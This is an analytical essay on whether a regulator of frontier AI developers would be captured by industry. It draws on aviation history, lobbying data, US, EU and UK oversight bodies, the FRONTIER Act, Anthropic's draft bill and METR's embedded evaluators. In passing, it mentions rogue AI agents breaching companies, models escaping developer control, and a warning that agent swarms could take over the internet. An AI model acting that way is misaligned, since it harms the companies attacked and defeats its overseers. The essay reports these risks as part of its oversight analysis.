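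The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, does not approve aircraft or fine airlines, so it has few favours to offer the industry and no approvals to defend. After both the ValuJet crash and the Alaska Airlines door-plug accident, it identified failures by the FAA as well as by the companies. However, the Board cannot force the FAA to follow its recommendations, and it usually investigates after harm has occurred.

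Public findings can still change policy by attracting attention. Moss and Carpenter cite research on three cases in which poorly organised interests defeated stronger ones, each after alarming stories in the press. In 1980, for instance, after reports of contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law that the chemical industry opposed. Another study found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists covered an issue. These results concern legislation and offer less hope for the routine decisions that reporters seldom follow.

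### When deregulation is the right remedy

Deregulation prevents capture by removing the regulation an industry could capture. Moss and Carpenter think abolishing regulation outright is justified only when capture is strong and nobody can fix it.

In the earlier example, a regulation's net benefit of $6 billion a year is outweighed by a $7 billion loss from capture, so repeal would leave the public $1 billion a year better off. But if a reform costing $0.5 billion a year could recover $3 billion of the loss, the regulation would produce a net benefit of $1.5 billion a year, making reform better than repeal. The case for repeal therefore requires evidence about the available reforms as well as about the harm.

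Repeal is best suited to entry-barrier capture. If a certificate keeps out new firms and prevents no accidents, the legislature can abolish it and keep the rest of the rule. Corrosive capture usually requires new leaders, more resources or a new agency, because the industry would often welcome repeal.

A legislature can remove barriers to competition without giving up safety rules. Congress did so in American aviation when it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board but kept the FAA.

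## Would a regulator of frontier AI developers be captured?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no specialised agency that must approve a frontier AI model before its release, as the FAA must approve an aircraft. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, deal with testing offices, export officials and a new European regulator. Any answer to whether a stronger regulator would stay independent is partly a forecast, but the existing bodies offer some evidence.

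### Who oversees the developers in December 2026

The main US office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access to models before release (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has no permanent legal standing, and neither the developers nor other officials have to act on its findings.

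CAISI has had only a peripheral part in decisions that more powerful officials made about AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and how the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argued that it amounted to licensing in practice. In September the heads of the largest companies signed an accord with President Trump.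 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. A California law signed in 2025, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

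The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the reporting duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident".

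The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. According to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

### The argument that oversight will drift

The case for expecting capture has four premises:

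1. A few developers have very large stakes in the rules.
2. The public's stake is diffuse.
3. A regulator would depend on the developers for knowledge and staff.
4. That dependence would bend its decisions.

If all four premises are true, oversight is likely to drift towards what the developers want, whatever its founders intended. But the argument needs every premise. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a company with more at stake will also spend more on hiring officials and supplying them with facts.

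The drift would count as regulatory capture only if it harmed the public and the developers had deliberately brought it about.

### Large stakes and divided companies

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year. A safety review that delayed the release by three months would cost it $2.5 billion, so lobbying would be worth $25 million for each percentage point it cut from the chance of such a delay. The loss would be smaller if its rivals had to wait too, because customers could not switch to them.

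The companies lobby as if the stakes are large. According to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with the industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

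Election spending has grown as well. According to Birhane and colleagues, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC to promote policies friendly to the industry. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections. Musk has many interests besides AI, so his donations are weaker evidence than the super PAC pledges of how much AI rules matter to the industry.

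The best objection to the first premise is that the developers want different rules. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California's legislature to add exceptions for open-source models to a 2024 safety bill. These would have helped companies that publish their models and left competitors that keep theirs private with the full burden. A divided industry cannot offer the "industry consensus" that one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues called by far the biggest channel of influence.

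Companies can also be at odds with the government and each other at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. None of the other four developers had an obvious reason to defend Anthropic.

But rival developers can disagree about which companies a rule should apply to and still agree about how a regulator should work. Every developer would probably like test results to stay confidential, reviews to have short deadlines and auditors to come from firms it knows. Few outsiders follow such details. Divisions among developers are therefore likely to protect the public better when legislators are debating a bill than when officials are carrying it out.

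### A worried public

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast. A month later, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These figures seem to contradict the idea that the public is too scattered to matter.

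The first poll does not contradict Olson's argument, because he claimed that members of a large group seldom act on their opinions, not that they have none. The exit poll is a stronger objection, since its respondents had voted and said that AI had affected their choice. The election also gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders promising to investigate AI companies.

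However, the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A data centre is visible and may raise its neighbours' electricity bills, so its opponents have a more concentrated interest than people who worry about unsafe models. A politician could please many of these voters by restricting construction, without asking how a developer tests its models for hacking ability.

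The public's stake in AI may also be far larger than the $5 a traveller would gain from an extra aircraft inspection. Suppose a rule would reduce each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The rule is worth $100,000 to a person who values her life at $10 million. Spending an hour worth $20 to support it is worthwhile for her if that raises the rule's chances of adoption by at least one in 5,000. This threshold is much lower than the traveller's, but a single letter would rarely meet it. If 10,000 letters together raised the rule's chances by one percentage point, each would add one in a million.

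Foundations can get round this problem, because one donor can pay for work that benefits everybody. Birhane and colleagues, for instance, say that the MacArthur Foundation and several other funders support the Irish research group behind their study. AP quotes the policy director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. The public therefore has professional advocates on AI, which air travellers mostly lack.

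The advocates have fewer people than the industry, and not all of them are independent of it. In the 2023 count, everyone outside industry had hired only 15 per cent of the lobbyists. Yew and Judge note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Researchers who rely on such grants may still criticise the companies, but they have a reason to choose their subjects carefully.

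Other industries could also oppose the developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the incomes of well-organised groups in education, health care, finance, law and the media, any of which might try to capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, for example, might press it to stop chatbots from giving legal advice. This weakens the prediction that developers will win, but it would not necessarily help the public, because a profession that wants protection from competition has little reason to care whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

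The second premise is therefore too simple. The public can influence elections and some legislation on AI, and it has experts who are paid to work on its behalf. But it will probably still give little attention to the routine decisions of a testing office.

### Who knows the models

A regulator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. CAISI says developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. CAISI also describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with it.

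Much of the expertise a regulator would need comes from the few companies it would oversee. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but the White House forced him out four days into the job. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His removal may have spared CAISI a conflict of interest, but it also deprived the office of a respected specialist and showed others that taking such a job was risky.

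People also move from government to industry. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a role at the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. One of their interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when hardly any experts were independent of the industry. Another expected the revolving door to become as large as the defence sector's once regulation began, because a company's fate could depend on how an agency interpreted one line of law.

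The British institute is the best counterexample. It too needs the developers' permission to test unreleased models, but it has had enough money and staff to find faults that the developers then acknowledged in their own reports. A regulator can produce knowledge as well as receive it, much as American drug regulation does by requiring trials. That would make it less dependent on the companies' judgement. It would still need their cooperation, though a legal right to test models could reduce that need.

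Public comments are another possible source of knowledge. Tran and colleagues (November 2026) collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets about AI (public files where an agency gathers responses to a proposed rule or request for information). They left out comments shorter than two pages and copies from letter-writing campaigns, then used language models to extract the sources that each remaining comment cited.

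At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mainly on websites. This counts against the idea that businesses were overwhelming the agencies with technical evidence, because their comments should then have cited the most sources.

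Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests a division of labour in which a company can describe its own experience while its association makes the legal case. Studying companies alone would therefore understate what the industry puts before an agency.

Tran and colleagues also looked for organisations that cited their own work. About half of the business comments did so, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. If self-citation narrows the evidence that officials see, a few organisations of several kinds are responsible for much of that narrowing.

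These results count against the idea that developers dominate public comments through the volume of evidence they cite. They are much weaker evidence about whether agencies depend on developers for information, because a citation count does not measure how useful a fact is. A university that cites 50 articles on cyberattacks may still not know what an unreleased model can do, which the developer could show with one unpublished test result. The study also could not measure whether the comments changed any decision, and it did not cover private meetings. Agencies appear to have plenty of independent evidence about AI in general, but they still need developers for evidence about particular models.

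### From dependence to decisions

A regulator that depends on the developers might still use their information to restrict them. The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because frontier AI regulation is so new that regulators have made few decisions to examine.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks. They asked which channels the industry was using to influence US policy.

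| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, a pattern called corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

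Interviews like these can show how influence might work and where to look for it, but not how often it changes a decision. Wei and colleagues recruited participants partly through convenience sampling and referrals, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer at the time. The experts were also describing a time before any of the three governments began enforcing rules on general-purpose models.

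The study by Birhane and colleagues lists 27 mechanisms and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles, but these counts are weaker evidence than they first appear because they depend heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned regulation and the capture of public debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second.

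Two people read each article independently, and at first they agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. In 35, they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which probably removed careless mistakes, but another pair of readers might have settled them differently. The study is useful as a list of tactics to investigate, but not for measuring their effect.

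Yew and Judge give a more specific account of how dependence could distort decisions, based on the companies' claims about safety. Developers publish voluntary policies that promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. They describe the tests as rigorous to support these policies, but stress that the science of testing is young when governments propose binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the 2024 California bill that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

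Yew and Judge see two claims as supporting each other. One is that the tests are rigorous, so the public can trust the companies to regulate themselves. The other is that the science is young, so governments should fund more research before they legislate. Research by universities and government institutes then makes the voluntary system more credible. A regulator could spend years improving the companies' tests without gaining the power to stop a release.

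But the two claims can both be true. A test may be good enough to reveal that a model can write dangerous software but too crude for a legislature to set a passing score that will still make sense in three years. Yew and Judge show how safety research can weaken oversight, but not how often it does. They do not argue that the safety techniques fail or that the companies are insincere.

If a company treats a test as reliable enough to justify releasing a model, it should also accept a bad result on that test as grounds for delay. Checking for this consistency is one way to tell caution from self-interest, and critics can check a regulator's standards in the same way.

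Recent American decisions are the best objection to the fourth premise. The export controls on Mythos and Fable hurt a developer with some of the world's most capable models. If dependence on a developer always produced leniency, the government would not have blocked its products. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the government's June 2026 directive on frontier models as proof that regulators can override commercial preferences.

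But these decisions did not come from a regulator that had weighed and rejected the developer's evidence. Transformer attributes the block to a struggle among people with access to the president, including senior officials and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, and its findings apparently had little effect. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A company has little reason to capture an agency whose findings nobody has to follow, and would do better to cultivate the president's advisers.

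This kind of decision poses a different danger from the one in the argument. A government that can block a model without publishing its reasons could do so to protect the public, punish a political opponent or help a competitor, and outsiders could not tell which. A finding of capture would require good evidence that another company brought about the decision, and there is none.

The industry has also lost several public contests over legislation, which would not have happened if the legislatures were captured. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a trade association's request for a veto (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

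Evidence of drift comes mostly from the later stage, when officials turn a law into detailed requirements. Birhane and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Developers took part in the drafting, and critics say that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. The Commission has also taken up the industry's call to simplify the Act before all of it has taken effect. Both changes fit the argument but don't prove it, because European governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules, such as fear of falling behind the United States and China.

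The law professor Gregory Dickinson accepts much of the argument and concludes that governments should avoid AI-specific laws. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that large technology companies are likely to shape such laws to their advantage, and that courts can deal with most harms under general rules on fraud, contracts and negligence. Those rules would be harder for one industry to capture because they apply to everyone. But courts normally act after harm has occurred, so they are a poor substitute for a safety regulator if the first serious accident could be very large.

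The argument gives good reason to expect steady pressure towards leniency, especially in decisions the public does not follow, but it does not show that the pressure will succeed. That depends on whether the regulator has its own experts and a legal right to test models, and whether someone outside the industry can check the regulator's work.

### Where the aviation comparison fails

The FAA's history is a natural guide because the agency also oversees a few powerful companies that know their products better than it does. An AI regulator may have an easier job in one respect, because every copy of a model is identical when it leaves the developer. Evaluators can therefore run thousands of tests on the exact product, whereas each new aircraft may have its own manufacturing defects, such as missing bolts.

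The public interest is harder to define for AI than for aviation. In the Southwest case, the FAA had a rule on crack inspections, and anyone with the records could see that the airline had broken it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, fairness, innovation and privacy. Critics who want to show that a regulator has moved away from the public interest must first choose among these goals, and the developer can respond by choosing a different one.

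Air accidents are also easy to see and count, and independent investigators examine the wreckage. But if a fraudster uses a model to write convincing letters, the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Even when a model does something plainly dangerous, the developer may be the first to know. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) links to a report on an AI hacking incident, the fourth of its kind, which became public because Anthropic revealed it.

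Without a reliable count of harms, neither a regulator nor its critics can easily show whether its rules work. Regulators can state the risk of flying in deaths per journey, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI, which might be harm per user, per task or per model. For the worst AI accidents, a clean record would be even weaker evidence of safety than it is for air crashes. If strict oversight kept the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and lenient oversight let it rise to 2 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would be 90 per cent under strict oversight and 82 per cent under lenient oversight.

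Crashes have repeatedly corrected the FAA's leniency, if only for a time, by bringing the press, Congress and accident investigators into disputes that had previously involved only the agency and the companies. An AI regulator could become more lenient for years without any event that drew outsiders in. The hacking incidents of 2026 helped prompt new testing, but other harms may be too gradual or scattered to have that effect.

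Airlines also have a reason to want safety even when their regulator is weak, because they lose customers when their aircraft crash, as ValuJet did. Passengers are their own customers and can book with another airline.

A frontier model can harm people who have never used it. If criminals use one to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can't penalize the developer by cancelling subscriptions, and its customers may still find the model excellent for writing software. Lawsuits could make the developer pay for some of the damage, but only up to what the company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion whose model caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

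## How current proposals for AI oversight would resist or invite capture

In the autumn of 2026, some critics said frontier AI developers wanted Congress to pass strict rules that would shut out smaller rivals and the makers of open models, which anyone can download and run. That would be entry-barrier capture. Others said the companies wanted rules too weak to bind them, which would be corrosive capture. Both accusations were about what the companies were trying to obtain, since Congress had passed no such rules.

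### Strict rules as a barrier to rivals

The entry-barrier accusation followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive urged the leading companies to slow down and proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

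David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The conservative columnist Erick Erickson developed the argument in Townhall. An audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up often cannot. (Erickson adds that Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, wrote most of the column and reached the same conclusion, but a chatbot's agreement is not evidence of what Anthropic intends.)

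If an audit and the staff to deal with it cost $20 million a year, they would add 0.2 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent to those of a newcomer that spends $100 million. An agreement to slow down would also save the leaders some of what they spend racing each other. Erickson noted that the essay never mentioned product liability, under which a company pays more when its product does more harm. He also pointed out that two Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund groups that campaign for AI safety. On this view, the leaders would write the standards, their investors' charities would train the inspectors, and Meta's open models would be hurt most.

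The developers' best reply is that the main proposals exempt small firms. The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *FRONTIER Act* requires an annual outside audit only for developers that, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The newcomer in the example would need neither. A developer just over the lower spending threshold would average about $333 million a year, so a $20 million audit would add about 6 per cent to its costs.

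The bill's history also counts against the accusation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June version that required licensed auditors at every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill required licensed verifiers only at much larger companies, but a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted a lower threshold.

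Slowing down might help those rivals. Erickson says the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders halved their pace and their rivals didn't, the rivals would catch up in about eight months, though they might take longer because they partly copy the leaders. An agreement on pace therefore protects the leaders only if it also binds the companies behind them. Whether Amodei's second step would do that depends on which companies the limits cover.

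Amodei wrote in a second essay in November that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that a company that complies with them should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Rules too weak to bind

On 16 October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order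 to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as Anthropic's bill, 50 people and $1 billion, and Anthropic says it took them from California law. The high threshold is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic in particular is trying to escape regulation. The FRONTIER Act does cover more kinds of harm than Anthropic's bill, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits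 without human supervision.

Critics have a stronger case on enforcement. Mowshowitz collects several of their comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two respects: it would give officials almost no power to write rules and make it harder for them to halt a model in an emergency. The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin pointed out that a judge would have to weigh how much a suspension would harm the developer, and that state courts would lose their power to order suspensions. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

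Mowshowitz reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated proposals the company had published in June and left out some of what it wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law, and he agreed that the bar for halting a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said the company had responded to the summer's hacking incidents by proposing to let courts stop a developer's internal use of a model, but the FRONTIER Act had already given the Commerce Department that power in July.

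Bullock suggested an innocent reason for involving a judge, namely that a developer might reasonably distrust the president. In June the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A rule that makes political abuse harder can serve the public as well as the company.

### How to tell which accusation is right

Carpenter and Moss's definition would rule out a finding of capture for now, because an unsuccessful attempt to influence the law has not changed it. But their standards show what evidence to collect.

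To show entry-barrier capture, investigators would need to find a requirement that adds little to safety, costs small developers disproportionately and became law through the efforts of large ones. A company memo recommending an audit because start-ups could not afford it would be strong evidence. So would a campaign to lower the spending limits, or continued support for a test after researchers had shown that it did not predict how dangerous a model was. A large developer's support for a law it can afford would, on its own, be very weak evidence.

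To detect corrosive capture, investigators could compare successive drafts of a bill with lobbying records, looking for provisions that independent experts considered effective but that disappeared after a developer objected. They could also compare a company's private requests with its public positions, and here Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2025 it lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The October draft would have overridden some of the strongest state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

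Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may ask for more in public than in private. Its lobbying on the next serious bill will be better evidence than another essay, and could also show whether distrust of the White House explains the October draft. That explanation would be convincing if Anthropic accepted emergency orders issued by an independent agency and subject to immediate court review. If it opposed those too, it would seem more likely that the company does not want anyone to be able to stop it.

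Both accusations could be true of the same law. A bill might require so much paperwork that small developers give up and still leave officials unable to stop a dangerous release. Each provision therefore needs its own assessment.

### Six designs

The current arrangement in the United States is a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The companies promised audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards.

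Several proposals would go further. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body paid for mostly by industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. In September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

An older idea is to have private regulators compete. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the required results and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms. Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would instead make participation optional and reward it with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model.

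The table compares these designs. It assumes that Sanders's agency would work like other federal departments.

| Proposal | Who pays the evaluator | Who chooses it | Who writes the test | Who can stop a release | Burden on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Unspecified; the first one relies on donors | The developer | Mainly the evaluator | The developer | None before it reaches the frontier |
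| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | The body does the work itself | The body, at first with the developers | The body, if its test becomes compulsory | None below a threshold the body sets |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms | The verifier, with government approval | The Commerce Secretary | Rises in three tiers |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer | The developer, from registered firms | The evaluator, with few government rules | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Falls on frontier developers |
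| Sanders's agency | Taxpayers | The agency does the work itself | The agency | The agency, if it has licensing powers | Depends on who needs approval |
| Competing private regulators | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms | The private regulator | The regulator or the government, depending on the version | The regulator's fee |

### Industry money and the example of FINRA

Hassabis wrote that funding for his proposed oversight body would "likely mostly come from industry". Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* argues that this would let the developers decide how much obstruction to tolerate, and cites FINRA as a warning. In 2024, regulatory revenue from member firms made up $958.8 million, or 59 per cent, of FINRA's $1.62 billion operating revenue.

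Tech Trenches also cites research by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA punished only 18 investment bankers in those years, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

FINRA's low number of penalties against investment bankers is a bad sign for an AI regulator on the same model, because frontier developers, with their complex business and expensive lawyers, resemble investment banks more than small brokerages. The low number alone does not prove leniency. Investment bankers may have broken few of FINRA's rules, or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, may have dealt with the serious cases. Proof would require evidence that FINRA knew about violations and ignored them.

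Industry funding does not have to corrupt a regulator. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest once a central fund paid them and the plants could no longer choose them. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes an inspector cannot stop paying. Each firm is also one of thousands of members. If five developers funded an AI standards body equally and voluntarily, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its budget. A compulsory fee set by law for many years would remove most of that threat.

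Letting developers choose their evaluators is probably more dangerous, and it can do harm even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of four qualified evaluators has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If somebody else assigns one at random, the flaw escapes 30 per cent of the time. If the developer can learn in advance which evaluators would miss the flaw, and picks one of them whenever it can, the flaw escapes 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

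Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent such "evaluator shopping". The FRONTIER Act would partly address the problem by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their sources of funding. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

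The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, thinks the threat of losing a licence would hold verifiers to a public standard while letting them improve their methods. But the threat works only if somebody notices bad work. The worst AI accidents would be rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years. Boeing's employees also made findings for the FAA under official authorisation, and the agency was slow to discover what they had missed.

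The government could keep private verifiers and still reduce this danger by assigning them to developers, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeat tests would be fairly easy to arrange, since both teams could examine identical copies of a model.

### METR inside Anthropic

The first large trial of embedded evaluators involves METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how well AI models work on their own and how they might escape control. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

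Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to those redactions. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. According to a Reuters report relayed by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

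Amodei compares the arrangement with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors work for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR is there by invitation. The comparison is also not entirely reassuring, because in Kwak's account of cultural capture a supervisor at a large bank told an executive "I'm one of you". Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff will learn more than outsiders could, but they may also come to see the risks as the staff do.

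METR's report of 5 November, from a separate project that began earlier, shows that such access can produce findings no outsider could have reached from public models alone. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI itself was much of the reason.

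Outsiders cannot properly check METR's work because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said in its summary of the redactions that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

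That reason is plausible, but the same redactions would protect a company hiding something embarrassing. Readers cannot tell the difference, though a government official with access to the full text could. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would see unredacted records, and the Commerce Department would have a secure process for receiving their reports.

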